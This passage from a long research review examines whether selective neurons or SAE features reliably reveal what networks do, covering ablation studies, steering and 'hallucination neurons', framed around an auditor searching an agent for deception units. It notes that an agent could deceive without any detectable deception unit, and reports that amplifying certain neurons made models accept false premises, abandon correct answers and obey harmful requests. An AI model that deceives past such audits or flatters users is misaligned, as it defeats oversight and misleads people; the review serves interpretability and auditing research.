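None of the 400 units would stand out in a ranking, because each one's true correlation with deception is only about 0.1. With 50 transcripts of each kind, chance alone typically produces correlations of that size, and the Bonferroni cut-off for 10,000 units is much higher, at 0.44.

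A readout also has to learn its weights from limited data. If the auditor weights each unit by the difference measured in those 100 transcripts, the 400 units still give about 98 per cent accuracy. If those 400 are scattered among 9,600 units that track nothing, the weights on the useless units add noise and accuracy falls to about 71 per cent. If the auditor selected only the top ten units, about three would be genuine, and accuracy would fall further to about 56 per cent, no better than with one genuine unit.

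The calculation so far assumes independent noise, but neurons often fluctuate together. If the noise of every pair of units has correlation ρ, then

total discriminability = d√N / √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A correlation of just 0.01 reduces the total for 400 units from 4 to about 1.8, and the auditor's accuracy to 90 per cent. Adding more units barely helps, because the total cannot exceed d/√ρ, which is 2 here. A single selective unit with d = 2 would do as well as the entire population. This is a better reason to study single units than the clarity of their labels.

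However, this limit applies only when the shared noise resembles the signal. In the formula, all units respond more to deception, so a fluctuation that raises them all looks like deception. If half of them responded more and half less, the auditor could subtract one half from the other, cancelling the shared fluctuation and restoring the total to about 4. Fusi and colleagues give an example of three neurons whose shared noise is much larger than their signal but runs in a different direction, so a linear readout can still separate all the conditions.

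### What happens when researchers keep only some neurons

Sun and Barbour (2017), in *Rate, not selectivity, determines neuronal population coding accuracy in auditory cortex*, tested the belief that selective responses carry more information. They recorded 171 neurons in two marmosets listening to six tones spaced an octave apart. When a tone begins, these neurons fire rapidly and respond to many of the tones. A fraction of a second later, they fire less and become more selective. According to the prevailing theory, the first phase signals that a sound is present and the second identifies it.

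The researchers trained three kinds of classifier to identify the tone from the neurons' joint activity. In short windows of equal length, accuracy was higher in the unselective first phase. When they adjusted the windows to contain the same total number of spikes, accuracy was about the same throughout the tone. One would expect this if the neurons fire roughly at random around an average rate. The relative error in estimating a rate from n spikes is then about 1/√n, or 20 per cent for 25 spikes and 10 per cent for 100, whichever phase they come from.

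The experiment supports less about selecting neurons than the title suggests. Sun and Barbour compared the same neurons at different moments rather than selective neurons with unselective ones. They also recorded the neurons one after another and combined the recordings later, so the data contain none of the shared noise that can limit how much information a population carries. The results do show that a population can become more selective without becoming more informative.

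Five studies measured which moving patterns neurons in different visual areas prefer, and reached conflicting results. Each first excluded neurons that did not respond well enough, but they used different criteria. In *The Effect of Inclusion Criteria on the Functional Properties Reported in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Mesa, Waters and de Vries (2021) applied all five criteria to the same 16,923 neurons from 66 mice. The strictest kept 6 per cent of them and the most lenient about 95 per cent.

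The choice of criterion often changed the results by about as much as the original studies had differed from each other. It even reversed a comparison between brain areas on which those studies had disagreed. Among the most reliable neurons, those in the primary visual cortex preferred faster patterns than those in an area called PM, but among the least reliable, those in PM preferred faster ones. This comparison matters for theories about how visual areas divide up their work. Selectivity for a pattern's orientation changed much less, perhaps because it is measured from responses to all directions, so one noisy response affects it less.

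Cross-validation corrected some exaggerated scores, such as those of noisy neurons that appeared perfectly selective for one direction because they happened to respond once. But reliable and unreliable neurons really do have different preferences, so a sample of the most reliable ones remains unrepresentative however accurately researchers measure it. Mesa and colleagues say the best criterion would reflect how much weight the next brain area gives each neuron, which nobody knows. They also think differences in anaesthesia, fluorescent indicator and other experimental conditions explain part of the original disagreement.

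### Evidence for specialised neurons

Specialised neurons are common in some recordings. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that responded only to number, only to the order of the numbers or only to the decision, as well as neurons that responded to more than one of these. In *Ripple-locked coactivity of stimulus-specific neurons and human associative memory*, 11 per cent of neurons in the human medial temporal lobe preferred a particular object, and most of these did not also qualify as place cells.

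Researchers have long debated whether neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in choosing between goods, fall into distinct classes that each represent one variable. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* reanalysed data from a group that had earlier assigned each neuron to a single variable. When the researchers allowed several variables per neuron, a single variable best explained 48 per cent of neurons, and a combination best explained the other 52 per cent. They warn against reading too much into the exact pattern, since noise and correlations between the variables affect it. Their method also sets weak effects to zero, so some of the 48 per cent may depend slightly on a second variable.

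The threshold for including neurons can make them appear to fall into separate classes. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed an artificial network that makes economic choices. It used a strict threshold, which required one variable to explain at least half of a unit's variation, to look for units in separate categories. It used a lenient threshold, which required only 0.5 per cent and statistical significance, to describe mixed selectivity in the general population. The paper interprets the two analyses together as a dual coding strategy. But if two variables are uncorrelated, the shares of variation they explain can't add up to more than 100 per cent. A unit fails the strict test if each variable explains 40 per cent of its variation, but passes if one explains 50 per cent and the other explains none. The strict sample will therefore look more specialised than the population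 even if no separate classes exist.

The number of variables in the analysis also affects how many units appear mixed. *Desegregation of neuronal predictive processing* studied a model network that learns to predict stimuli. The share of units with mixed responses doubled as the stimuli became more complex, and units that signalled only prediction errors became rare. Most units were mixed when the analysis included all the stimuli the network had learned, rather than two selected pairs.

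The best evidence for choosing selective neurons comes from the inferotemporal cortex, which monkeys use to recognise objects. Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, showed two monkeys eight silhouettes, including a camel, a jeep and a face, and gradually changed one shape into another. They scored each of 99 neurons from 0 (equal responses to every image) to 1 (a response to only one). Neurons that were selective along one series of shapes were usually selective along another, with a correlation of 0.70 for one pair of series. In another 28 neurons, selectivity for shape and for texture correlated at 0.68, or 0.42 after subtracting background activity.

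In this brain area, then, the list of the most selective neurons does not depend much on which images the researcher uses. (In AlexNet, by contrast, different measures of selectivity produced different lists from the same images.) Selective neurons also kept their order of preference among the eight shapes better when the shapes changed size, with a correlation of 0.55 between selectivity and this stability. This may be partly because selective neurons respond more consistently in general. After Zhivago and Arun corrected for consistency, the correlation fell to 0.31 but was still significant.

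A label such as "prefers the camel" is therefore more likely to remain accurate after a change of size if the neuron is selective, but the strength of the neuron's response is less reliable. Selective neurons were more sensitive to size, position and orientation, so one might respond weakly to a camel because of where it appears. It would be especially risky to treat a weak response from these neurons as proof that the preferred object is absent. The sample is also not a full cross-section, since the 99 neurons were those of 366 that responded to both kinds of image change. Including all 155 visually responsive neurons gave the same results with weaker correlations.

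### Which lessons apply to artificial networks

Some of these problems come from recording with electrodes and microscopes. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, including the silent ones, and need not discard any before looking at the distribution. They can also test far more inputs. A unit that responds to 0.5 per cent of inputs would respond to about 5,000 of a million random ones, so researchers would not mistake it for a unit that responds only to Jennifer Aniston.

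An artificial network normally produces the same activity for the same input, so it lacks the trial-to-trial noise that limits neurons. But transcripts vary in topic, length and style, and this variation affects many units at once, so it acts like shared noise in a readout for deception. If most of the deceptive transcripts are about money, for example, a change of topic could raise or lower hundreds of "deception" units together, and averaging over more of them would not remove the error.

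Artificial units can also have mixed selectivity, which differs from polysemanticity and superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated properties, as the neuron for cat faces and car fronts does. Superposition can cause this, but so can a rotation, in which a network with enough room for all its features spreads each one over several neurons. Choosing better directions, as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do, can in principle undo a rotation. But a change of directions can't reduce unit X to belief and assertion, because X represents a third variable that no weighted sum of the other two can reproduce. An SAE might give X its own feature, but someone would still have to recognise what the feature's examples, half of them false claims and half false denials, have in common.

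The largest advantage of artificial networks over brains is that researchers can much more easily test whether the network uses particular units. A researcher can silence the selective units, then silence an equal number of unselective ones instead, and compare how much performance the network loses in each case.

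## Removing selective units from artificial networks

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about the results of this comparison. The experiments up to 2023 described here used image-recognition networks that are now outdated, but since 2025 researchers have had the same disagreement about sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in language models.

### The dispute of 2018

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much a network's performance drops when the unit is removed. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer network that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and the 50-layer ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They computed each unit's CCMAS score for the class it responded to most, then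 held the unit's activity at zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers of the two larger networks showed no correlation. The results were similar for mutual information, which also counts partial information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues warned that analysing highly selective units "may be misleading", but added that they had tested selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

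Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides damage to individual classes. They removed units from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. When they removed an AlexNet unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy on scenes fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

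Because the worst loss is selected from 365 classes with 200 test images each, some of it will be due to chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activity, removed one of the resulting directions, and rotated the activity back. The worst losses were smaller for these random directions than for real units, although chance could inflate both equally. The network therefore depends more on its units than on arbitrary directions.

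Selectivity also predicted how large a unit's worst loss would be, but it was less useful for predicting which class would suffer that loss. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for every class, then tested it on new copies of the network. It was right for only 38 per cent of units, though random guessing would be right for less than 1 per cent.

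The two groups' results are compatible, since Zhou and colleagues also found that no single unit mattered much to overall accuracy. A safety audit is better modeled on tests of accuracy for particular classes. Deception may make up as small a share of an agent's behavior as waterfall images do of the Places dataset, so an auditor who silences a unit and checks average performance will learn little about whether the agent uses that unit to deceive.

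### One unit or many

Suppose ten units each add one point to a network's score for "bedroom", and the network gives that answer if the score is above five. Silencing any one unit leaves a score of nine, so the answer stays the same. Each unit looks useless when a researcher removes them one at a time, yet the network can't recognise a bedroom if all ten are removed. Removing single units can also overstate their importance. If the answer needs two units at once, silencing either one destroys it, so each seems responsible for the whole effect.

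Removing several units together reduces the problem of other units duplicating a removed one. For each class in Places, Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. They apparently chose the units using the same images on which they measured the damage, which probably inflates these figures. Because they chose units by damage rather than selectivity, the experiment does not show that selective units are the important ones.

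In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained dozens of small networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, then removed neurons in order of their selectivity or their mutual information with the class. When they ranked all the neurons of a digit network together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing neurons at random, which fits the results of Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked the neurons within each layer separately, removing the most informative or most selective ones usually did the most harm.

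Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Suppose an early layer has two neurons with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. A later layer has two with selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but when all four are pooled, selectivity seems to make a neuron less important. This can happen in real networks because early neurons supply general features that all later layers need, while later neurons are more selective and often duplicate each other. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, which had 500 neurons, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

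The paradox does not explain away the earlier findings, because Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer of their larger networks separately and found a negative relation or none. Those networks used batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activity, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation in networks trained that way. Zhou and colleagues also found that training made a difference. When they randomly silenced units in one layer of AlexNet during training, individual units in that layer mattered less to particular classes, and units in the layer before it mattered more. A result from one network may therefore not apply to another with the same design but different training.

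### Training networks to have fewer selective units

All these experiments removed units from networks that had learned to work with them. They can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to learn such units in the first place. To answer that question, Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training itself. A network normally learns by minimising its classification error. They added a second term, called a *regulariser*:

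loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos averaged selectivity within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units would not dominate. When α is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive α has the opposite effect. They did not apply the regulariser to the output layer, where each unit has to represent one class. They trained 20 copies of a network at each setting, using CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table gives their main results for lowering selectivity.

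| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | 0.5 points lower |
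| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | about 1 point lower |

Lowering selectivity also improved the accuracy of a ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet by more than one point. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase tested (α = 0.1) did significant harm, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. Neither units falling silent on most images nor units becoming stuck on the first class they preferred explained this fall.

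A network might reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted combinations of units. These also became less selective under stronger penalties, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. In the other layers, then, the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into combinations.

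These networks classified images about as well as ordinary ones, or better, even though their units were far less selective. An agent could similarly be good at deceiving people without having any unit that responds selectively to deception, and two equally capable agents could differ in whether an auditor can find such a unit. But ordinary networks may still rely on their selective units, and perform worse if those units are removed after training, even if they could have learned to do without them. The penalty also applied only to selectivity for classes. A unit that detects beds responds to bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so it can be easy to interpret without being very selective for any one of them.

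It is puzzling that networks learn selective units if they can do without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed ResNet-50 through 90 passes over ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and fell over the next few. Removing selective units from these layers generally hurt accuracy more at that stage than later. Strongly penalising selectivity from the start impaired the network for as long as the penalty lasted, but a penalty that began after the first pass had little effect. Early and late layers also had similar activity at first. The researchers suggest that the late layers were relying on crude class signals from the early ones, and that the selective units in a finished network are mostly left over from this phase.

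Even during that phase, removing the most selective units from the early and middle layers did less harm than removing the same number at random. It did more harm only in the last block of layers. So in most layers of this network, the most selective units matter less to overall accuracy than typical units do.

### Better predictors of damage

A unit that is almost always silent can have a high CCMAS, even though holding it at zero changes very little. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a unit's overall activity helps predict the damage from removing it. For each class and layer, they split the units into four equal bands by selectivity, then split each band into four by average activity. They removed each of the 16 groups in turn and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranked list of 1,000 answers.

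In AlexNet and three other networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage on average. In one layer of AlexNet, removing this group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of labels for pictures of bookcases. Removing neighbouring groups did far less damage in AlexNet, though several other groups also mattered in the newer ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. Part of the effect of activity may come from the method, since setting a very active unit to zero changes the network more than silencing a quiet one. The replacement value also matters, as Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activity did more damage than holding them at zero, perhaps because a unit that is silent on most images is rarely near its average.

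Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each group of units to recognise the class. The probes did well both on units that responded more to the class than to others and on units that responded less to it. But removing the units that responded less did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class, even though a probe could recognise it from those units.

More recently, Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, studied a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Removing certain channels was already known to impair its face recognition specifically, so it should have been an easy case for selectivity measures. They compared four such measures with a ranking of channels by the damage their removal caused. The measure that agreed best, which compares the average responses to faces and to other things, correlated with that ranking with a magnitude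 of only 0.29. It labelled up to 20 per cent of individual units as face-selective, while the other three labelled at most 3 per cent.

Lado and Dobs then trained classifiers to distinguish 100 people using the activity of 96 channels chosen by each measure. All four sets of channels gave about the same accuracy, so decoding accuracy did not help determine which set of selective channels best matched the ones the network relied on. The study covers one category and mainly one network, so the figure of 0.29 may not hold for other categories or networks.

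### SAE features that respond and features that steer

Researchers who want to steer a language model often choose an SAE feature by looking at the text that activates it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined whether such features also have the expected effect on what the model writes. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most strongly promotes when converted directly into a next-token prediction. A feature's *input score* is the share of its top-activating tokens that are on this list. To calculate its *output score*, they sharply raised the feature's activation while the model continued the words "In my experience," and measured how far the listed tokens rose in the model's predictions.

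Among 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in the early layers and output scores in the late ones, while features in the middle layers mostly scored low on both. One early feature responded strongly to the word "primary". Raising its activation moderately had no visible effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature for "hair" had an input score of zero, but raising its activation produced coherent sentences about a girl's hair.

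A feature with a low input score can still be easy to interpret. A feature that helps to predict "hair" might respond to the words that usually come before "hair", and someone could describe those words clearly, but the description wouldn't match the feature's effect.

Arad and colleagues also tested steering on AxBench, a benchmark that rates text from 0 to 2 for including the intended concept, reading fluently and following instructions. In the original benchmark study, SAE features scored only 0.19 and 0.14 in two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores and got averages of 0.55 and 0.47. They report a two- to threefold improvement. However, their own results without the filter were 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. It also dropped the concepts whose features failed the test, which may have been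 harder to steer towards. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models to see whether those with more interpretable features were better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs the more interpretable one steered better about 65 per cent of the time. They then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.13 to 0.33, but the correlation with interpretability dropped to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. The improved scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. The study compares whole SAEs, so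 it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better than the others.

The best evidence for choosing features by their activity comes from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They matched features to topics using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. To match the tag "baseball", a feature had to be active in most posts with that tag and in few without it, which is a stricter test than reading top-activating examples. After they removed features with low output scores, the rest steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of additional training, though not as well as a prompt. Even without that filter, they found the features "surprisingly causal" of their labels. However, they studied only the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each, so the results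 show that a well-tested label can identify a feature that steers, but not that most labelled features do.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why a unit's activity alone cannot show how changing that unit would affect the output. Suppose two units always have the same activity on ordinary prompts, and the output copies the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the first has no effect. Collecting more ordinary prompts can't reveal this difference, because the two units never differ on them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the network's activity in a direction in which it never varies on the observed prompts, those observations alone do not determine the effect's size or sign.

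A researcher with access to the model's weights can get the missing information from the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each part of the activity changes. Guo and colleagues use it to estimate the effect of an intervention, which they call its *attribution*:

attribution = average over prompts of (change in activity × gradient of the output)

The method does the multiplication for each component of the activity and adds up the results. This requires one extra backward pass through the network per prompt, so it takes much less computation than silencing thousands of features in turn.

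They tested the method on four language models and eleven tasks, such as recalling facts and doing simple arithmetic. For example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on activity selected 39 features for this kind of task. Silencing the one it ranked first barely changed the probability, but silencing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, much as Templeton and colleagues did with their Kobe Bryant prompt, so the overall results are more informative. When silencing a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe. The probe did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It also read activity only at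 the last token, where many of the features were never active.

In a fairer test of selection, up to ten features per task were chosen on one set of prompts and silenced on another. In every combination of model and task, silencing the features with the highest attribution changed the output more than silencing those chosen by correlation. In three of the four models, the highest-attribution features also did better on average than those chosen by the method from the Turkish example.

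Attribution is only reliable for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to about five times their maximum activation, as Templeton and colleagues did with the secrecy feature, most predictions were off by more than half the actual effect. Like removing single units, attribution can also miss spare copies. In the example of ten units voting for "bedroom", a tiny change to any one vote doesn't change the answer, so all ten would have an attribution of zero.

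## Hallucination neurons and value neurons in language models

Researchers can also choose units by training a probe on thousands of them at once and keeping the ones with the most weight. Two recent studies used this method on language models. According to one, a few neurons drive *hallucinations*, confident answers that are false, and according to the other, a few neurons represent the model's expected reward.

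A set of neurons may predict a behaviour, affect it, or be the only place in the network that holds the relevant information. Neurons that predict hallucinations on new questions can serve as a warning even if the network does not use them. Reducing hallucinations by changing these neurons requires evidence that they affect hallucination. An auditor who finds them inactive can rule out hallucination only if no other neurons play the same role.

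### Information that a network encodes but does not use

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) distinguished between whether a neuron predicts a grammatical attribute, such as a word's gender, and whether the model uses that neuron. They studied M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and compared three ways of ranking a layer's 768 neurons by how informative they are about an attribute. "Linear" uses the weights of a linear probe. "Gaussian" adds neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that most helps a classifier that assumes neuron activity follows a bell curve. "Probeless" uses no classifier and ranks neurons by how much their average activity differs between attribute values, such as masculine and feminine.

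Researchers usually judged such a ranking by the accuracy of a classifier that reads only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov found that this measure conflates the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. In some cases, a Gaussian classifier did better with the neurons in reverse order than a linear classifier did with its own best neurons, partly because the Gaussian classifier tended to memorise words.

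To find out which neurons the model uses, they shifted the activity of the top neurons from the average for one gender towards the average for the other:

new activity = old activity + α × (feminine average − masculine average)

with a larger α for neurons higher in the ranking. The shift succeeds if the model then predicts the same word in the other gender. For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons did this for 37 per cent of predictions. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero never did it, and produced errors in only 1 per cent of predictions. In most of their tests on that layer, about 400 of the 768 neurons could be set to zero without any effect on the output. A null result from silencing neurons is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores them.

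The Gaussian ranking was best at finding small sets of neurons that predict an attribute, but Probeless usually did best when the researchers shifted the neurons. That comparison favours Probeless, because the shift is proportional to the same difference in averages that Probeless uses to rank neurons. But Linear also beat Gaussian in most of the shifting experiments, without this advantage. So the neurons that best predict an attribute are not necessarily the ones that best control it.

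### How researchers found the hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied six language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they selected neurons in five steps:

1. They asked the model trivia questions, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 to which it always gave a wrong answer rather than admitting that it didn't know.
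2. They used GPT-4o to mark the words that contained the answer itself.
3. They calculated each neuron's contribution to the output of its layer, ‖hⱼ‖/‖h‖. Here h is the output of the layer's feedforward part, hⱼ is the part of it that comes from neuron j, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They averaged this over the answer words and, separately, over all the other words.
4. They trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, to give 1 for the answer words of wrong answers and 0 for everything else. An *L1 penalty*, which charges for the total size of the weights, set most weights to exactly zero.
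5. They kept the neurons with positive weights and called them H-Neurons.

In Gemma 3 4B, this left about 35 of 348,160 neurons. In every model it left less than 0.1 per cent.

The H-Neurons predict errors. On new trivia questions, where half the answers were wrong, probes that used only these neurons were right 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for probes that used the same number of random neurons. The advantage was similar on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, the H-Neuron probes were right 72 to 97 per cent of the time in five of the models, but only 43 per cent of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

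The comparison with random neurons shows that the selected neurons are unusually informative, but not that only they carry the information. In Mistral 7B, random neurons identified made-up answers to questions about non-existent things with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for the H-Neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when a user doubted them, and obey harmful requests. The trend was weaker in the larger models and not always steady. The researchers concluded that the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even when the response is false or unsafe.

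This is evidence of an effect, but Gao and colleagues did not scale random neurons the same way for comparison. The test with misleading text also includes an instruction to answer from that text, so a model that does so is partly just following instructions. The study also can't show that suppressing the H-Neurons is harmless to the model's knowledge of trivia, because Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly to keep the trivia score high under suppression.

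### Why an L1 penalty makes the choice partly arbitrary

A probe with an L1 penalty minimises

prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₙ|)

where each θ is a neuron's weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always have the same activity. The prediction then depends only on θ₁ + θ₂. If the total is 1, the penalty is λ whether the weights are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 1), so nothing in the formula favours one neuron over the other. An *L2 penalty* adds up the squares of the weights instead. It charges 1 for (1, 0) but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so the two neurons share the weight.

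When neurons are near-copies, the L1 penalty often leaves only one of them. The algebra is simplest for linear regression, with every variable scaled to the same spread and the error measured as half the mean squared error. Let c₁ and c₂ be the correlations of the two neurons with the label, with c₁ slightly larger, and let r be the correlation between the neurons. Neuron 1 alone would get the weight c₁ − λ. Neuron 2 gets a positive weight only if

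c₂ − λ > r(c₁ − λ)

Let c₁ = 0.300, c₂ = 0.295, r = 0.97 and λ = 0.2. The left side is 0.095 and the right side is 0.097, so neuron 2 gets no weight, even though it predicts the label almost as well as neuron 1. If these are the true correlations, neuron 2 would correlate more strongly with the label in about one in five new samples of 2,000 examples. The probe might then keep neuron 2 and drop neuron 1, and it would detect hallucinations just as well.

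Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, September 2026) tested whether this had happened with H-Neurons. They repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using trivia, biomedical questions and general web questions. They evaluated the probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector). In Gemma 3 4B, probes using only four to nine neurons each reached 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web questions.

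This replicates the finding that a few neurons can predict errors. However, Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as errors, whereas Gao and colleagues had excluded them, so the new probes may partly detect that the model is declining to answer.

The evidence for choosing these particular neurons was much weaker than the evidence that they could predict. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. On its own, this is weak evidence that the choice was arbitrary, because a partner with r = 0.7 in the example above would also have received weight (0.095 is more than 0.07). But some correlations were as high as 0.97.

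Repeating the selection gives more direct evidence. Cavus and colleagues selected neurons again using each of five *bootstrap* samples, which are new training sets drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. They measured the overlap between two sets of neurons by dividing the number in both by the number in either. For example, two sets of ten that share six neurons have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. The average overlap was 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for web questions.

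Two small random sets drawn from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one, so the procedure does repeatedly select some of the same neurons. Still, a good part of the list changed from one bootstrap sample to the next, and entirely new questions would probably change it more, because bootstrap samples reuse the same examples. The list also depends on the penalty. When the researchers switched from L1 to L2 and took the same number of top neurons, the new list included at most a quarter of the original neurons.

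### Two tests of transfer that disagree

If H-Neurons reflect a general tendency to make things up, a probe trained on trivia should also work on other subjects. Gao and colleagues had tested this only on other factual questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, April 2026) tested it on six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. In each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Vaddi and Vaddi trained a probe on each domain and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and all five models showed a large gap. They concluded that each kind of knowledge has its own hallucination neurons.

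Cavus and colleagues got better transfer in all six combinations of their three datasets, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87. Both studies trained probes on TriviaQA, the same collection of trivia questions, which allows a rough comparison:

| Probe trained on TriviaQA, tested on | Study | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions | Cavus and colleagues | 0.868 |
| General web questions | Cavus and colleagues | 0.721 |
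| Moral judgement | Vaddi and Vaddi | 0.634 |
| Finance | Vaddi and Vaddi | 0.617 |
| Science | Vaddi and Vaddi | 0.604 |
| Law | Vaddi and Vaddi | 0.582 |
| Computer code | Vaddi and Vaddi | 0.510 |

The most likely explanation is that the two studies tested different kinds of error. Cavus and colleagues used only datasets where the answer is a short fact. In most of the datasets Vaddi and Vaddi used, the model has to choose an option or assign a category, such as whether a financial news sentence is positive or whether a piece of code is vulnerable. A wrong answer on these tasks is not obviously a hallucination. Neurons that signal a failure to recall a fact might well work for medical questions but be useless for judging sentiment.

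Some transferred probes did much worse than chance, which also fits this explanation. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler possibility is that the probe tracks which option the model chose. If a model's mistakes are mostly wrong "yes" answers on one test and wrong "no" answers on another, neurons that track "yes" will predict mistakes on the first test and correct answers on the second. Small samples may also contribute, since some tests had as few as 26 examples.

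The studies also used different models and measured contributions differently. Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied a neuron's activity by the length of its output weights, which keeps the sign of the activity and doesn't divide by the layer's total output. Nobody has yet run both kinds of task on the same models with the same formula, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

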